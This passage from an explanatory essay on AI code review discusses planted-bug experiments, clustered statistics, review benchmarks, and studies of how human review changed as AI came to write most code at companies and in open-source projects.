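Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are examples of the required behaviour that a computer can run as tests. They caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman wrote each one to catch a known bug, so comparing them with the AI reviewers isn't fair. The result does show that a written rule can expose a defect that a reviewer can't infer from the code.

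Each experiment had only five bugs, and Zietsman chose them to test this idea, so the results can't show how common such bugs are in real code or what share of them AI reviewers miss.

### Why 24 trials can be worth only eight

The third experiment had 100 reviews but still only five bugs. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and bug, the model found the bug either every time or never, so repeating the review added little information.

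Statisticians call this clustering. If each case has m trials and the results within a case have correlation ρ, then n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For three trials on each of eight cases, that is 24 if the results within a case are unrelated (ρ = 0), 12 if ρ is 0.5 and only 8 if they always agree (ρ = 1).

In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) withdrew a claim because of clustering. Kwon planted defects in eight files and ran three trials of AI review on each file. The models reviewed the file once in one version of the process and twice in another. The table shows how many of the three trials found the planted defect.

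| File | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 of 24 |
| Two passes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 22 of 24 |

A standard test that treats the 24 trials as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, which would normally count as significant. But the two versions differed on only five files. If the second pass made no difference, each of those five would be equally likely to favour either version. The probability that all five favour the same one is

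2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625,

which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In another comparison, with an outside review tool, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon concluded that the study couldn't separate any of the versions it compared.

The second pass accounted for only 2 of the 8 extra finds. The two-pass version had already found the defect in 20 trials after its first pass, 6 more than the other version, although both used identical prompts for that pass.

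The second pass may still help. Kwon calculated that a study would need 12 to 25 files to have a good chance of detecting a moderate effect, and that running more trials on the same eight files wouldn't make up for having too few files. Clustering also weakens Mahmud's finding that AI reviewers missed three times as many real bugs as mutants, because the 504 judgements of each kind came from 12 models reading the same 42 designs.

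### Benchmarks built from real changes

Several organisations have built larger tests from real pull requests. They use "recall" for the detection rate and "precision" for the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct.

In October 2026, GitHub released ReviewBench, a set of representative pull requests with an answer key drawn from several sources (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, *ReviewBench*, 2026). The key has 352 human-checked problems in 219 pull requests, according to *ReviewBench can calibrate an AI reviewer. It cannot authorize a merge* (2026). GitHub scores reviewers against this key and also gives a second score that credits valid problems missing from it. Suppose a reviewer makes ten comments, of which four match the key, three describe other real problems and three are wrong. Its precision is 40 percent on the first score and 70 percent on the second.

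*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses bugs reported in open-source projects, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) and *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) use problems that human reviewers had pointed out. The ReviewBench that Hollon describes is separate from GitHub's benchmark of the same name, and the software company LangChain made it from its own code. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the latest results on GitHub's ReviewBench.

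| Source of result | Answer key | Best recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | GitHub's ReviewBench, critical bugs only | 66% |
| Pereira and colleagues | 584 bugs reported after the change | About 33% |
| Kumar | Problems that reviewers flagged in 350 pull requests | 31% |
| Hollon | 64 problems that reviewers flagged | About 30% |

Kumar gave the models only the changed lines and concluded that AI review is still far below the level of human experts. The benchmark can't show that, because its answer key consists of what human reviewers found, and those reviewers would automatically score 100 percent. A different person reviewing the same changes would miss some of the problems too, since reviewers at Lucent rarely found the same defects as one another.

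*CR-Bench-v2* has the opposite bias. Developers had merged all of its bugs before anyone reported them, so any human review had failed to stop them. A tool that found a third of the bugs that get past people would usefully add to human review. However, the projects are public, so the models may have learned about some of the bugs in training. The choice of tool also matters a great deal, since Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1 percent.

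Many of the problems in LangChain's benchmark depend on the company's own rules, such as the rule that every database query must check which customer the data belongs to. As in Zietsman's experiments, a reviewer can't recognise such a mistake from the changed lines alone. One model did much better on 20 of the tasks when Hollon told it to trace how the rest of the system depended on the change and gave it more computing effort. Its combined score for precision and recall rose above those of two other models, but they hadn't received the new instructions.

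GitHub has also tested its AI reviewers on live pull requests. Pogorelec reports estimated recall of 57 percent for the cheapest version, at a median of $0.19 per review; 61 percent for the middle version, at $1.18; and 67 percent for the most thorough, at $7.90. The middle version had the highest precision, at 75 percent, so a quarter of its comments didn't point to a real issue. The recall figures depend on how GitHub estimated the total number of issues. GitHub tested the most thorough version only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable.

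Most of these benchmarks come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Qodo, which sells a review tool, made its benchmark by planting 580 issues in 100 real pull requests. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* acknowledges that the publisher's own product often wins. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), from the company Martian, discloses that part of its answer key builds on data from companies whose tools it evaluates.

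### Whether models miss their own mistakes

A model that misunderstands a rule when writing code may misunderstand it again when reviewing. Zhou used a reviewer from a different company for this reason but didn't test whether it caught more defects. In five trials, however, the coding model and the reviewer both came from OpenAI. The reviewer rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per trial, compared with averages of 1.6 to 2.8 for coding models from other companies. It doesn't seem to have been more lenient toward OpenAI's model, but rejection counts don't show how many defects it missed.

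In Zietsman's first two experiments, Claude reviewed code that a Claude model had written, but the bugs were planted rather than mistakes Claude had made unintentionally. In the third experiment, Claude and Codex, which come from different companies, missed the same two of five bugs. Claude and Amazon Q, which also uses a Claude model, got different results on two of the five. The rules a model had learned seemed to matter more than who made it, but five bugs are too few to establish this.

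GitHub found that running the same model again helped less after the third run, and attributed this to bugs that each model consistently misses, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*). The smaller gains alone don't prove that explanation, because gains would shrink even if the model didn't consistently miss any bugs. If each run had an independent 60 percent chance of finding each bug, the second run would add 24 percentage points to the share of bugs found, the third about 10 and the fourth about 4.

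Better evidence comes from mixing models. On a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together found 66.2 percent of the critical bugs in GitHub's benchmark, compared with 61.3 percent for the best arrangement of either model alone. But GitHub counted single-model arrangements among the possible mixtures, so the best mixture could never score lower. Picking the best from a larger set of options on the same 219 pull requests can also produce a small advantage by chance.

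Neither these results nor the studies Zietsman cites show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. To find out, researchers could have two models write code and then have each review all of it for unintentional defects. If model A missed 30 percent of its own defects and 20 percent of model B's, A's defects might simply be harder to find. But if B also missed 30 percent of its own and only 20 percent of A's, difficulty couldn't explain both results, and having a different model review the code would catch more defects.

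## Review at a company where AI writes most of the code

A detection rate applies only to code that somebody reads. Experimenters gave their reviewers a program and time to study it, but reviewers at a company have to divide their time among all the changes their colleagues submit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company until AI was writing about 90 percent of its changes.

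In June 2025, the chief technology officer of this mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

### How the study measured the effect of AI

The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. A simple before-and-after comparison would count the whole increase as an effect of AI, even if pressure from the target or a busier year caused some of it.

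Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could compare developers who had started with those who hadn't. Suppose one developer starts in July and goes from 20 changes a month to 30, while another without AI goes from 20 to 24. Whatever raised the second developer's output probably raised the first's too. The estimated effect of AI is therefore 30/24, an increase of 25 percent instead of 50.

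The method assumes that the two developers' output would have grown at the same rate without AI. In support of this, the output of developers who adopted AI hadn't been growing faster than the others' beforehand. But they mostly chose when to start, and some may have started just as they began a busy project. Also, few developers were still working without AI by early 2026.

The main estimate is that AI had raised its users' output by 46 percent as of April 2026. Other ways of calculating the average effect give increases of 14 to 42 percent. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at about the same time, so the study can't show whether AI caused it.

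The review figures have no comparison group. Automated review also reached everyone at about the same time, so He and colleagues could only describe how review changed across the company.

### Fewer changes with a human reviewer

The number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers. The share of changes with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent, while the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent.

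The last two columns of the table convert the percentages to numbers of changes, starting from 100. The row for approvals without a comment is the difference between the two published shares.

| Human review | Share before | Share at the end | Changes before | Changes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
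| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, even though the share of changes they commented on fell by almost half. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and there were more reviewers. Most of the extra review work was approvals without comments, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer.

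An approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The reviewer may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the problems. Before AI, most review comments weren't about defects anyway.

How much the decline matters depends on whether people read the changes they approve without comment. Suppose defects are spread evenly across changes and people find half the defects in any change they read. If they read everything they approved, the share of defects that human review caught fell from about 45 to 34 percent. If they read only the changes they commented on, it fell from about 20 to 11 percent. The actual loss could be smaller if the company sent the riskiest changes to people.

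Reviewers didn't neglect AI-written changes more than others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes written with AI were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging.

Among changes that people commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before AI use took off. That figure rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner because more changes went through without people commenting on them.

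### What reverts fail to capture

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes. That share should have risen if weaker review had let many more bad changes through.

The number of reverts still rose. By April 2026, developers were each making an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts as before, and 1.8 times as many changes overall. A developer who had made 100 changes, including 2 reverts, would now make 180, including about 3. Reverts would fall from 2 percent of that developer's changes to about 1.6 percent.

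Developers also fix many defects without a revert. A programmer who discovers that the library charges people on day 14 will probably correct the faulty line and keep the rest of the change. Undoing the whole change becomes harder once other code depends on it. An unnoticed defect can't cause a revert, and the latest changes in the study had little time to fail.

The records also don't link each revert to the change it undid, so they can't show whether colleagues undid AI-written changes more often than other changes. AI-written changes were less likely to be reverts themselves, but that may only be because people usually undo changes by hand.

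He and colleagues therefore also looked at repairs. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project in the week after an AI-written change was merged than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the extra fixes may just reflect busier authors. Authors submitted a fix within a week after nearly half of all changes, so a modest increase caused by new defects would be hard to detect. The test also doesn't count repairs by colleagues or any made after two weeks.

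Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall. The researchers had no records of which bugs developers fixed. They might have been old bugs that developers previously had no time for, or new ones that AI had introduced.

He and colleagues concluded that there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but the evidence is too weak to show that review caught as large a share of defects as before. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) makes the related point that figures collected when code is merged reveal little about how the code behaves afterwards.

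### How long it would take to read everything

The company's figures allow a rough, illustrative estimate of how long one author's changes would take to read, though He and colleagues didn't measure reading time. The estimate assumes 200 lines an hour, the pace the Personal Software Process recommends to programmers.

| Per author, per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 21.2 | 44.3 |
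| Median lines per change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes × median lines | 742 | 2,702 |
| Hours for one reader | 3.7 | 13.5 |

By this estimate, the time needed rose 3.6 times, because there were twice as many changes and the typical change was longer.

Multiplying the median change length by the number of changes understates the total, because the median doesn't depend on how long the longest changes are. If five changes have 10, 20, 35, 60 and 1,000 lines, the median is 35, which gives an estimate of 175 lines, but the reader has 1,125 lines to read.

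He and colleagues also report that the average number of lines each developer changed in a month, after capping the very largest changes, rose from 5,246 in early 2025 to 12,505 in April 2026. Reviewing that many lines at 200 an hour would take about 26 hours and 63 hours, respectively. These totals may be too high, since they can include generated files that nobody needs to read line by line. They also grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.4.

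If all developers reviewed as much code as they wrote, each would need 63 hours a month to review it at the recommended pace, or more than 14 hours a week. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational company, the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). The survey was at a different company, but a team with that much review time couldn't read all of this code at that pace, even with only one reader per change.

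### Where output stalls after coding

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increases about six months after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, while interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer.

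| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests submitted | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI hasn't sped up, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They fitted a model to the autocomplete figures and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in human work. The higher the value, the more easily code can make up for a shortage of human work.

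The table is weaker evidence about review in particular. Much of the drop comes between lines and commits, before anyone asks a colleague to review the code, and some of those lines may just be wordier code. Review happens between submitting a pull request and releasing the software, but so do testing and planning. Also, a project that publishes one release a month still publishes one when the release contains twice as many changes.

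At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of merged changes per engineer more than doubled, partly because many changes no longer waited for human review. A bottleneck in review can therefore lead to less human review instead of less output.

### Agent-written changes in open-source projects

Studies of public projects disagree about whether people review AI agents' code less than human-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no review of any kind, but many of these were in projects that may review little code from anyone. The table covers only projects with both agent-written and human-written changes. Its last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

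| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any review | 71% | 65% |
| With a human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Human review comments per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People took part in reviewing almost the same share of agent-written changes as of other changes, but wrote fewer review comments on the agent-written ones. The comment count excludes instructions to AI agents, which made up about a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes. It includes brief remarks such as "thanks", so it only roughly measures how closely people examined the changes.

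Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend to the one at He's company. The share of merged agent-written changes that had no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the same share as for human-written changes.

They warn that such results depend on what counts as independent review. A developer who asks an agent for code and then checks it could be counted as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. For 40 percent of the agent-written changes, that developer's check was the only one by a human. Agent-written changes had more independent review than human-written ones if the developer counted as a reviewer, and less if the developer counted as an author.

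A person who reviews many agent-written changes may also become less strict. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30 to 37 percent, and the share requesting changes fell from 11 to 6 percent. Reviewers also wrote about a fifth fewer comments on specific lines as they gained experience.

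Yu and colleagues thought habit was the most likely explanation. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents also received updates in 2025, and if their code improved, it deserved more approvals and fewer comments. The study had no measure of code quality that could tell the two explanations apart.

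These results and those of Agarwal and colleagues could both be right if projects started requiring a person to approve more agent-written changes while each reviewer checked them less closely. The growing number of silent approvals at He's company would fit that pattern.

### Whether AI reviewers relieve the bottleneck

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. In many of the projects, reviews that an AI agent started, or that involved several agents, led to faster decisions than reviews by people alone, but the study found no matching improvement in quality. It judged quality by warning signs, such as changes of more than 500 lines, rather than by missed defects. Projects tended to use agents on larger changes, so some of those signs were present before the review began.

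Quick feedback may also encourage people to submit more. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer after its introduction in February 2025. The projects merged human-written changes faster, but submissions increased and the people in charge had more reviewing to do. Changes from automated accounts took longer to merge, though this may not apply to agent-written code because most of those accounts followed fixed rules and weren't AI agents.

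In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56 percent of those who had worked before AI coding tools said it had become harder to keep up with reviews, and 22 percent said it had become easier. People who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty than others, perhaps because overloaded reviewers were more likely to turn to AI.

Even so, 78 percent of the respondents who answered a question about quality said AI had made their reviews better. Elsewhere in the survey, 47 percent said they now failed more often to review as thoroughly as they wanted, and 19 percent said they failed less often. Both could be true if AI finds problems that a hurried reviewer would miss. But the respondents were judging their own reviews, and the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment greatly overestimated how many defects they had found.
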